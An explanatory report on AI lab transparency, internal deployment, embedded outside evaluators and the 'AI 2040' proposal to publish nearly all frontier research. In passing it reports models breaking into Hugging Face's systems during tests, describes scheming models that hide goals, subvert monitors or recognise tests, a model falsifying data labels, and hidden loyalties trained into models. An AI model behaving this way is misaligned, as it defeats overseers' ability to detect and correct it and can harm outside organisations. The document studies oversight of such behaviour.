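# How far AI labs can open their internal work to outside scrutiny, and what it costs

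## What happens inside an AI lab and who can see it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies, usually called AI labs, develop them. These include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most of what determines a model's behavior happens inside the lab before the public can use the model. The labs also use their newest models for their own programming and research. Outsiders know mainly what the labs choose to publish about this work.

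Researchers, officials and some of the labs themselves have proposed ways to open this work to scrutiny. The mildest proposals would have labs disclose selected facts. Others would place independent evaluators inside the company, or officials with legal rights to information, and the most far-reaching would have labs publish nearly all frontier research. Each would give outsiders a better view of the risks. But secrets could leak to competitors or foreign governments, staff would have to spend time on visitors, and outsiders would find it hard to stay independent of a company whose goodwill they need.

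### From research to release

A model begins as research. Staff run small experiments to find out which data, designs and training methods work, and keep the results in code, internal documents and chat channels. Colleagues can read much of this, while outsiders get the papers the lab decides to release.

The training run comes next. It is a very large computation that sets the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers shape it into an assistant or an agent, partly with example answers and partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in artificial environments and a grader rewards success. Developers periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that point in training. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* (2026), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models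 for deceptive behaviour, lists the other records of a run: the datasets, the environments and reward signals, the rollouts (transcripts of the model's attempts), and the decisions developers made when something went wrong. Few people outside the training teams see any of this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such records can contain. Anthropic reported that a configuration error had made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes, which could teach a model to reason less openly. A tester with only the finished model could hardly have found this error.

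Once a checkpoint works well enough, the lab may start to use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Internal use can produce logs of what each AI agent did, warnings from automated monitors, lists of permissions and incident reports. Safety and security staff read these, but outsiders normally do not. The logs may also be incomplete. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* advises readers to assume that a company cannot see all the ways its staff use its models unless the company says otherwise. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of traffic. But Charnock and colleagues point out that its monitors of model reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests during which OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging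 Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Safety testing overlaps with all this and intensifies towards the end. Staff check whether the model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network, and whether it deceives its users. They keep the scores, transcripts and assessments of the safeguards. Outsiders have usually come in at this point. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), many independent testers work through public interfaces or short periods of pre-release access, which have rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. Government bodies in the United States and Britain, and the nonprofit METR, have had deeper access in some cases. Even so, Holz writes in the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?* that results from tests of unreleased models and from containment experiments are largely inaccessible outside the labs.

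At release, customers get the model and the public gets a system card, the lab's summary of its tests. Some labs add a risk report, a longer assessment of the dangers. Logs of customer use then accumulate on the lab's servers. Not every model is released. Stix and colleagues expect labs to keep a growing number of advanced systems for internal use only, possibly for as long as they are in use.

### Why tests of the finished model leave gaps

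Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside evaluators often received the final checkpoint shortly before release. In the paper, Stix and colleagues argue that this timing doesn't suit AI, because internal deployment is itself a source of risk, even before customers have access.

Their argument starts with the system a lab uses internally. Labs experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Safeguards often reduce capability, so staff have a reason to prefer weaker ones, and the lab has less commercial reason to refine a system's safety when no customer will see it. An internal system may also have permissions that customers' copies lack, such as using the lab's computing clusters, changing the company's code, or accessing its successor's weights and monitoring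 tools. And the lab can apply the system to its most valuable task, building the next model.

Stix and colleagues describe two dangerous scenarios that could follow from this. In the first, an AI system that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend does a growing share of AI research, gains computing power and influence, and passes its flaws to later models before anyone notices. In the second, the system may obey perfectly, but the few people who control it could build up economic and political power while governments remain unaware of how far the technology has advanced.

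Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence in 2025. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before release, and it finished Voice Engine, a speech system, more than a year before making it public. Stix and colleagues commend OpenAI's caution over Voice Engine, but delaying a release for safety also lengthens the time in which outsiders see nothing. Stronger evidence came in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models under test had got into other organisations' systems. Those incidents confirm that harm can reach outsiders before release, but they arose in security testing and do not directly support the scenario of concentrated power.

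A separate argument is that hidden goals may be easier to detect during training than at the end of it. According to Apollo Research, a model with hidden goals escapes detection only if it behaves well whenever developers can catch it and nobody can follow its reasoning. Both conditions may hold by the end of a training run. Earlier, while the model is still learning to conceal its aims, it may spell out its reasoning in text that an evaluator could read. Apollo Research considers this pattern more likely than not but is very uncertain, and nobody has yet observed such a model emerge from ordinary training. Apollo Research also plans to assess training runs itself, so it has a stake in the conclusion.

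A model's behaviour can change during training in ways that affect testing. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the rate at which the model remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of reinforcement learning. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which makes good scores at the end of training harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has suggested testing at intervals across a model's life, for instance when a model still in training overtakes the previous best. Earlier tests would help track changes in the model, but they would not reveal whether the company's monitors cover all its agents or whether anyone reads the warnings.

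### Why different information is sensitive for different reasons

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety: some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. How strong these reasons are depends on the material.

Model weights are a lab's most valuable asset, since anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its safeguards. The files are very large, so a lab can partly protect them by limiting how much data leaves its network. This limit also helps protect training data and transcripts of model reasoning, because a competitor would need them in bulk to train an imitation.

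Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to build and train models, are harder to contain. Apollo Research notes that a few sentences may be enough to reveal a training method or the source of a dataset, and that network controls cannot stop an evaluator from remembering it. Labs therefore rely on non-disclosure agreements. An earlier paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), recommends that technical information be viewed in an isolated room during monitored sessions, but that information about procedures be shared through ordinary access under a non-disclosure agreement.

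Customer data differ from a lab's own secrets because they contain other people's. Conversations and uploaded files can include medical details, business plans or source code, and a lab that is willing to show them to a third party might still not be allowed to.

Incident records describe how a safeguard failed. Attackers can use them until the weakness is fixed, and plaintiffs can use them in court. Charnock and colleagues recall that a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Staff discussions contain less technical detail but reveal doubts, disagreements and unfinished plans. They are useful to an evaluator because employees may tell a visitor what they have not told their managers, but employees are easily discouraged from speaking openly.

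Even basic facts about an unreleased model can be sensitive. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) places a model's capabilities, its testing schedule and the name of its developer in the most restricted of six levels. Only researchers directly involved may know these facts, and they refer to the model by an animal codename.

### Depths of access

Outsiders can approach this material by degrees.

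1. Published documents are open to everyone, and the lab selects their contents. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that researchers at rival labs study one another's system cards and risk reports, but that these generally lack the practical detail that would make them most useful.

2. With a questionnaire the outsider chooses the questions, though the lab still writes the answers and the outsider has little means of checking them. California's law SB 53 creates a related duty: developers must regularly send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

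3. Testing of unreleased models lets outsiders produce evidence of their own. The simplest form allows them to send prompts and read replies; "white-box" access adds the weights, the architecture and the model's internal activity. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes an advanced level at which evaluators also receive the lab's full internal test reports and may need more than 20 working days.

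4. A short on-site investigation brings evaluators to the company's live systems and to the people who run them. They can follow up a surprising answer on the spot, but only within a narrow question and a stay of days or weeks.

5. Employee-like access means roughly what a member of staff in a similar role can see. At Anthropic, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports, six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions, that is, to remove certain sensitive information from what they publish.

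6. Under continuous supervision, officials watch one company all the time and have a legal right to information, so that their access does not depend on an invitation. The models for this come from industries such as banking and nuclear power, where the law already provides for inspectors on site.

7. Publication of the research itself puts the work before everyone, competitors included. It is wider than the other arrangements without being deeper in every respect. Under total research transparency, the proposal that nearly all frontier research be visible to the world, the weights would stay secret.

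### Chronology

- Before 2025: outside evaluators mostly test models through public interfaces or brief access before release.
- January 2025: METR, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, argues that such tests miss misbehaviour during training and internal use.
- April 2025: Stix and colleagues publish their analysis of internal deployment.
- 2025: OpenAI gives Apollo Research limited access to the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.
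- February and March 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI open internal models to METR for its *Frontier Risk Report*.
- March 2026: METR reports on three weeks that one of its staff spent attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems to find their weaknesses.
- July 2026: OpenAI models break into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test.
- July and August 2026: METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spend six days at OpenAI investigating the incident.
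- September 2026: frontier AI companies promise outside evaluators employee-like access, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records.
- 15 October 2026: Anthropic announces that a METR team has begun work with such access.
- 5 November 2026: METR publishes its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, from which Anthropic has redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.
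- 16 November 2026: OpenAI signs agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
- 16 November 2026: Apollo Research announces, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months.

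## The case for publishing nearly all frontier research

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed that AI labs make nearly all of their research public. The proposal is part of *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. The group was already known for an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, in which a race between labs ends in disaster. Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

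*AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. They delay it until 2040, ten years after the date *AI 2040* forecasts without such a deal. Each country can cripple the other's AI computing capacity, but would lose its own by doing so. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the aim as roughly a decade of slower, transparent development. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), announcing *AI 2040*, call it "the least bad plan we currently know of" and present it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

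The plan needs openness because the two governments have to decide which kinds of AI research are too dangerous, and they can do so only if they and their advisers know what research is going on. Kokotajlo objected to secrecy before this plan existed. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guessed that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before its public announcement. He expected that, by default, only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff would know about the first AGI (AI with human-level ability across the board) for some months.

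### How the information would flow

The paper sets three conditions for any scheme. The two governments must be able to check each other's use of computing power without relying on trust. The model weights must be safe from hostile states. Ordinary people must also keep their access to frontier models, because they learn more from using a model than from reading its test results.

Total research transparency would meet these conditions with two kinds of data centre. Research data centres do everything that goes into producing new model weights, including experiments, training runs and the work of AI agents that help with research. Inference data centres only run approved models for users. Anyone may send requests to them, but only verified model outputs may come out, so people can use a model without being able to copy it.

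The labs would still own and run the research data centres. Several companies' buildings would stand on one campus, where American and Chinese auditors would use monitoring devices to make sure that each company logs its activity. The logs would go into two databases. An opaque internal database would hold the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes as it works), some of the training data and some hyperparameters (the settings of a training run). No human, including the company's own researchers, could look into it directly. A transparent internal database would hold everything else, such as code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI agents. People inside the site's security boundary could read it, and everyone else would have to request what they want to see.

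Anything that leaves the site in answer to a request goes into a free public database, which also logs what researchers do on the clusters and what outsiders ask for. A member of the public might request a piece of code, or have an AI agent search the internal database and write a short report on one line of research. Outsiders could also buy computing time inside the site and run experiments on a half-trained model, as a lab's own researchers can.

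Under the proposal, a lab would protect its weights by capping all outgoing information at about 1 megabyte per second and auctioning the bandwidth. At most 86.4 gigabytes could then leave in a day. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, has a weight file of 2,000 gigabytes, so copying it would take up the whole channel for about 23 days. A thief who could hide in only 1% of the traffic would need more than six years. But 100 megabytes of code could leave in under two minutes, and a written description of a new training method in a fraction of a second. The cap therefore protects the weights while hardly slowing the spread of algorithms, as intended.

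The cap offers limited protection. A thief who compressed each parameter to half a byte would need the full channel for only about six days, though an unexplained stream of that size would stand out in a public record. The cap also doesn't cover the much faster connection that must carry finished weights from the research data centres to the inference data centres.

### How much secrecy would save

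The paper compares its proposal with two more closed ones. Under filtered transparency, researchers and computers are kept inside a security boundary, though researchers can go home. Auditors report on what happens inside, and the public gets their reports, possibly redacted, once both governments have approved them. Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors stay on site and may not send any information out. The paper also considers a ban on all large-scale AI research, which would remove the need for secrecy but also rule out new models.

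| Proposal | What leaves the research site, besides finished weights | How well the public can judge safety arguments | Authors' estimate of algorithms leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, within the data cap | Very well | about 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Auditors' reports, and researchers who come and go | Depends on the redactions | about 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Nothing | Not at all | about 14% |

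These percentages are very rough guesses. The authors are not security experts and would like security experts to make better estimates. Even under total research transparency, they expect about a third of algorithmic progress not to spread, because some of it is hard to pass on, such as huge libraries of training environments, software that fits one type of hardware, or methods that only work at great scale. They want regulators to steer labs towards this kind of progress, and towards gains from extra computing power, so that labs create fewer secrets that are easy to pass on.

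Moving from total research transparency to filtered transparency lowers the estimated leak by 20 percentage points, and moving from there to algorithmic security lowers it by another 33. Redacting reports therefore prevents less leakage than confining researchers, which fits the paper's claim that they would carry most of the algorithms out in their heads. However, algorithmic security also ends the reports, so confinement does not account for all of the 33 points. Filtered transparency looks like a poor choice on these numbers, since the public loses sight of much of the research and nearly half of the algorithms still leak. Algorithmic security keeps most of them secret, but only if researchers accept something close to internment and everyone outside trusts a handful of auditors.

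The estimates don't account for time, however. A published algorithm reaches a rival the same day, while one that a researcher remembers and passes on may take months to arrive and longer to reproduce. Because the plan is meant to gain time, that delay matters, and a 20-point gap could understate what filtered transparency saves.

The authors ultimately favor openness because they consider bad regulation a greater danger than covert projects, meaning secret efforts to build advanced AI in breach of the deal. Openness helps such projects, but secrecy leads to worse regulation because fewer people can spot mistakes.

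### Who can criticise a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an AI system is safe enough to use. If labs keep their research secret, the only experts with up-to-date knowledge to help officials judge a safety case will work for the company that wrote it. Officials could ask rival labs, which would gladly point out a competitor's recklessness but share its interest in avoiding rules that bind the whole industry. If the research were public, academics, nonprofits and foreign experts could also check the argument, and courts could more easily judge whether a regulator had acted reasonably. Safety researchers outside the leading labs could also work on the newest models, which few of them can do now.

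The best practical evidence for this comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, for which four labs answered questions about their internal models. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, recalls that each question needed an obvious link to the risk of misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend). METR therefore had to know roughly what argument it wanted to make before it saw the evidence. It could ask whether a lab's models reasoned in a form humans cannot read, but not for a detailed description of the lab's training process. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors. Many new considerations came up once the labs had finished their redactions and METR could talk to more colleagues.

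Cotra's experience is good evidence that a small group working under confidentiality misses things. It is weaker evidence for publishing to everyone, because the new ideas came from talking to peers, and a few dozen trusted outsiders might have supplied them.

Better criticism also has to lead to better decisions. In one *AI 2040* episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to go on learning after release, and outsiders quickly notice because the research is public. American regulators want a ban but their Chinese counterparts don't, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until China agrees to a ban on both sides. A critic, writing in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, likes making knowledge about training public but objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes. International agreements normally narrow what the parties can fight over, whereas this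 one gives them better information and leaves the outcome to their relative power. A co-author of the plan replied that openness plus the mutual threat would still improve on the present situation, and offered to adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. The critic answered that the lack of a procedure would itself deter governments from signing. This seems right, since a government about to expose its economy to a rival will want to know how disputes will be settled.

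### Whether openness would slow the race

AI labs say they are under pressure to move faster than they would like. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a pause.

*AI 2040* argues that total research transparency would weaken this pressure. A lab's main advantage over its rivals is its algorithms. If everyone sees a new algorithm at once, the lab gains little from finding it first. The paper gives the example of "neuralese", a design in which a model reasons in numbers that people cannot read, instead of in text. Many researchers want to avoid it, because readable reasoning helps them catch bad behaviour. (All four labs in METR's report stated that they did not use such designs.)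 Yet each lab has a reason to explore it in case a rival does. If all research were public, each lab would see that nobody else was exploring it, and would have little to gain from doing so itself. If only government auditors could look, a lab could still hope to keep the advantage, and would have a motive to persuade the auditors that neuralese was safe.

This argument works best for discoveries that are easy to copy. A lab with more chips, better data or more customers can still profit from a public algorithm before its rivals do, and even a short head start may be valuable. Openness also hasn't held research back in the past. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and other companies built their products on it. Publication can lower the reward for each discovery while making the next one easier. *AI 2040* relies on direct limits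 on algorithmic research to slow the pace, with openness as a backup.

Fudenberg and Koh model a related question mathematically. Two firms each develop a technology at a steady speed until they decide to stop, and stopping is final. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development also carries a risk of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. This risk depends on the more advanced firm's technology and ends only when both have stopped.

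Let *g*(*t*) be the proportional rate at which further development raises a firm's profits when both firms have reached level *t*, and *λ*(*t*) the rate at which disaster occurs at that level. A firm that expects its rival to stop wants to continue as long as *g*(*t*) is greater than *λ*(*t*). For example, it continues if another month of work would raise profits by 5% and the risk of disaster that month is 3%. Once *λ*(*t*) exceeds *g*(*t*), each firm would rather stop, provided the other stops too.

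If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond this threshold, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. If the firms learn this slowly, they may race forever, which would make disaster certain. If they learn it faster, but not immediately, they will eventually stop, though they may go somewhat too far because each would prefer to stop second.

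Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects the other of being a type that never stops. If trust is low, the firms race to disaster no matter how quickly each learns of the other's decisions. At intermediate trust, better monitoring can at first make things worse. A firm that will soon learn of its rival's decision loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is very fast. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, concludes that any slowdown would need both information from companies and tools for verifying it.

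The model supports using openness to enforce an agreement, and it gives a reason to prefer very quick detection to a partial step toward it. The firms in the model never share their discoveries, so it does not test the claim about incentives. It also suggests that openness cannot replace trust when each side believes the other will race regardless.

### Hidden loyalties and cheating

A model has a hidden loyalty if its developers have deliberately trained it to serve some person or group in secret. Such a model might give honest help to millions of users and still side with its maker in a political crisis. Developers have to train some values into every model, so they can hide a loyalty by not showing all of the training. Supporters of total research transparency think it would practically end this threat, because monitors from both countries would track every step of training and publish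 the record. A loyalty could then stay secret only if the two governments colluded. Under filtered transparency, the auditors might be too busy to notice a loyalty, or might overlook it because they share the company's politics.

Cotra agrees in more moderate terms, saying that openness would make it much harder to insert hidden loyalties into systems that governments and militaries may come to rely on. Her caution seems justified, because a company could try to teach a loyalty through the part of the training data held in the opaque database, which no human could read directly. Outsiders could look for the loyalty by experimenting on checkpoints, but a well-hidden one might appear only in rare circumstances that nobody thinks to test.

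Public records would also make it harder to break other rules. A company planning an illegal training run might fool a few overworked auditors, but it could not predict what analyses thousands of strangers would run on its logs. Cotra adds that rules could be simpler. For example, companies have promised not to put too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, and several have reported that they did so by accident. With open logs, nobody would have to define "too much" for every case in advance, because informed outsiders, including researchers at rival labs, could object as soon as they saw a problem.

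Publication would help dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. One argument for it is that this would help protect against any one company or government gaining excessive power. But it would also make a slowdown harder to arrange, because fifty companies would have to agree to it instead of five.

### Covert projects, safety theatre and the American lead

Proponents of publishing nearly all frontier research concede that covert projects would get most new algorithms for free. They rely on a shortage of computing power to hold such projects back, and estimate a chance of around 10% that one would surpass top human experts undetected before 2040. Critics reply that someone might publish an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware is enough, or a technique that makes freely downloadable models dangerous. Proponents answer that such breakthroughs have been rare, even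 though people have long looked for them.

A harder problem is that this policy, unlike most others for AI labs, largely cannot be reversed if it fails, because nobody can take back what a lab has published. The proposal itself estimates a roughly even chance that the deal will dissolve or seriously weaken by 2040. If it does, the race will resume with more competitors, all of whom know how to build the most advanced systems.

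The authors also worry about safety theatre, meaning work that makes a lab look safe without making it safer. A lab that must publish everything may avoid experiments that could embarrass it, such as tests of whether its models misbehave. Under filtered transparency, by contrast, only auditors and perhaps other companies would see bad results. This drawback is central to the proposal because the value of public criticism depends on which experiments labs choose to run. Outsiders with access to the models could run some of the missing tests themselves if they can pay for the computing time.

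The plan would also expose users to surveillance, because governments would monitor most inference to make sure nobody uses it for forbidden research. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan limits computing with guaranteed zero data retention, where the provider keeps no record of a conversation, to the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. The equivalent of as many as 100 billion could run without that guarantee. If businesses and politicians consult AI about everything, this would give governments extraordinary power to watch them. One of the authors replied that the plan would still work with far more private computing, and that governments could abuse AI even more easily without the plan. The monitoring supports the agreement between the two countries more than it supports openness at the labs, so a lab could publish its research without it.

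Proponents of total research transparency admit that leading labs and much of the US government would probably oppose it. The labs would lose their most valuable secrets, and the United States would lose part of its lead over China. The think tank IFP, whose proposals Clark summarises, recommends extending the American lead to give the country more time to manage the risks of automated AI research. IFP also wants more transparency about that research, better verification technology and the option of international cooperation. The two sides disagree about whether a lead makes the world safer. A lead helps only if the leader uses the time to be careful, and the AI Futures Project expects the winner of the race to have a small lead and not to slow down on its own.

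China might not want the deal either. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and lists many industries in which China is ahead, from batteries to industrial robots. A confident China might see no need for such an invasive agreement. The plan's defender replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to sign. This is fair, but both countries have to want the deal at the same time.

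Cotra shares the authors' enthusiasm but doubts that their plan is politically possible. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up very valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to surrender much of its advantage over China. She expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop, and warns that anything short of full openness will make it harder to know whether AI systems deserve trust. In September 2026, Cotra proposed the more modest aim of having outside investigators publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. As with full publication, rival labs could then learn from details that they find socially and legally difficult to exchange in private.

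### Sharing internal models with rival labs

A narrower proposal, internal model transparency, would let labs keep their research secret, but once a lab deployed a model for internal use, it would have to offer the same model to researchers at other labs. *AI 2040* contains a milder measure with a similar purpose, which would limit how far a lab's internal models can get ahead of its public ones.

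The proposal targets the race to automate AI research. Suppose Anthropic has the best coding model and Google DeepMind the best model for science. Anthropic can use its coding model to build a better science model and overtake Google DeepMind there too. If Google DeepMind's researchers could use the same coding model, they could combine it with their own data and stay ahead. If rivals could use its research tools, a lab would gain much less from building better ones and might prefer to let others pay for them. Labs already compete by restricting access to such tools. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI staff were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shortly before the launch of GPT-5.

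Rival labs could also test one another's unreleased models. Safety teams at other labs might have found problems in the OpenAI models that later broke into Hugging Face's systems. A wider version of this arrangement would give evaluators such as METR the same access. A regulator would only have to check that a lab offers outsiders the model its own staff use, rather than inspect every experiment. The United States could start with its own labs without waiting for a treaty, though Chinese labs could meanwhile keep automating their research without restriction.

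Even this check might be difficult, because a lab could offer a weakened copy or charge prices nobody would pay, and someone would have to decide which companies count as rivals. Coding models also earn a lot of money, so labs would keep improving them. In the short term the rule might even speed up AI development by helping companies that had fallen behind compete again. Rivals could also train an imitation on the model's answers, which would weaken the lab's reason to build the model but also spread its abilities further.

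Internal model transparency would open labs to less scrutiny than its name suggests. Outsiders could learn what a model does by using it, but they could not see how the lab trained it, what permissions it has inside the company, or what its monitors recorded. Someone would still have to inspect those records inside the lab.

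## The case for evaluators who work inside the company

A lab can let someone read its internal records without publishing them. Under a proposal that gained wide support in the autumn of 2026, a small team from an independent organisation would work inside the company, see almost everything that staff see, and publish its conclusions. The public would learn whether the lab's safety claims hold up, while training methods and security weaknesses would stay confidential. Supporters call the team's members embedded evaluators.

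Anthropic wants its evaluators to understand its systems about as well as the company itself does, and to share their reasoning along with their conclusions. Shareholders, similarly, don't read a company's ledgers themselves but rely on an auditor who has read them. This only works if they have reason to trust the auditor, so the terms on which evaluators enter a lab matter as much as what they can see there.

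Having evaluators work inside the company exposes much less than publishing nearly all research. The evaluators are few enough to sign non-disclosure agreements, and rival labs don't receive each new algorithm the day it is discovered. The arrangement also needs no treaty or new law, so a lab can start on its own.

### What a team inside could check

A test of OpenAI's Astra model shows how little outsiders may learn from a nearly finished model. Apollo Research had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But 41–51% of Astra's samples included remarks that it might be in a test. Because of these remarks and the short testing window, Apollo Research concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

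OpenAI might have trained the falsification out of the model, or the model might have learned to recognise the tests in which falsification counts against it. Repeating the same test would not show which. Evaluators inside OpenAI could check what the training rewarded, and whether the falsification rate fell just as the model's remarks about testing became more common. They could also read transcripts of the model doing ordinary work for OpenAI's staff, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

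Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) turns this approach into a programme. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and in particular attempts by a model to subvert the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. A developer should be able to make four claims with confidence:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
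2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. No model attempted it during internal deployment.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, the developer would detect it.

Each claim makes up for a weakness in another. Good test results mean little if the model recognises tests, so evaluators also examine internal use. Monitors could miss problems there, so evaluators also check whether the monitors would catch subversive reasoning. Monitors that read a model's reasoning work only if training has not taught the model to hide it. The faulty rewards that Anthropic found in its own training could have taught a model to do this.

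These claims are easier to refute than to confirm. One transcript of a model disabling a monitor would disprove the third claim, while six people reading samples of the logs for months could say only that they had found nothing. Their report would still be worth more than the developer's assurance, provided readers knew how much the team had searched and what it could not access.

Other risks depend more on the company than on the model. Apollo Research's examples, which draw on METR's work, are whether monitors cover every use of a model and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Evaluators can learn such things from documents and conversations, but only if they know what to ask, which was METR's difficulty when it prepared its *Frontier Risk Report* from outside. Someone with an employee's account can read internal material before deciding what to ask. This is probably the best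 argument for broad access, because the most serious problem in a lab may be one that no outsider has thought of.

METR accepts that a company may remove confidential evidence from a report. Under its October 2026 principles for work inside companies, METR keeps the right to disclose the removal and whether any of its findings depended significantly on the missing evidence. Readers can then give less weight to a conclusion whose evidence they cannot see. METR had to use this right in its first report from inside Anthropic.

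Some people who have worked in the labs also want outsiders there. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety staff see risks first and rely on outside experts to work out how to address them. OpenAI had fired the three a week earlier, in October 2026. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, so both have first-hand experience of such cooperation and reasons to defend it.

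### Checking whether labs slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants embedded evaluators to verify that labs are slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He writes that AI has advanced very fast since about the summer of 2026 and that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. A lab that slows down will want to know whether its rivals are doing the same, so he calls embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability" of any promise to slow down.

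Fudenberg and Koh's model supports him on this point, because its two firms stop racing only if each quickly finds out what the other is doing. A team that can see training runs and plans might report a breach early, whereas outsiders would notice nothing until a stronger model came out. But verifying a slowdown demands more than checking a safety claim. Evaluators can spend a few months judging whether one training run rewarded subversion, then leave. To verify a slowdown, they would have to stay, watch all of the lab's large training runs, and be free to tell other companies, or someone those companies trust, what they saw.

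### The promises of September 2026

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's pledge before disputing METR's independence. Under the pledge, each frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared the team to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed immediately, without waiting for other labs.

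Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that his company would do the same. He did so after details of the Hugging Face break-in had shaken the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, responded favourably to Amodei's plan too (Karpf, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026).

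Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, by Anthropic's account, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much weaker than Altman's or Amodei's. A company could arguably keep it by hiring auditors for one narrow test, whereas outsiders can check a promise of "employee-like access" by asking what an employee can see.

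The Accord fits the White House's preference for the industry to police itself, which Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. One official told her that the leading companies had to agree among themselves on what they wanted, and were free to restrain their own models if they thought the situation so dire. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, welcomed what the companies were doing but objected that it rested only on their goodwill.

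Others tried to define what the promises should mean. On 18 September, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five demands:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the company and control their own reports, and their payment should not depend on what they find.
2. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
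3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. Companies should have only a limited time to redact a report, and should do so only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, for example with lawsuits, and evaluators should be able to count on their funding in such cases.
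5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and be able to speak to employees one to one.

The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who were in a position to do the evaluations themselves. The people from these three organizations therefore have an interest in generous terms for evaluators, but they also have experience of what goes wrong when the terms are less generous.

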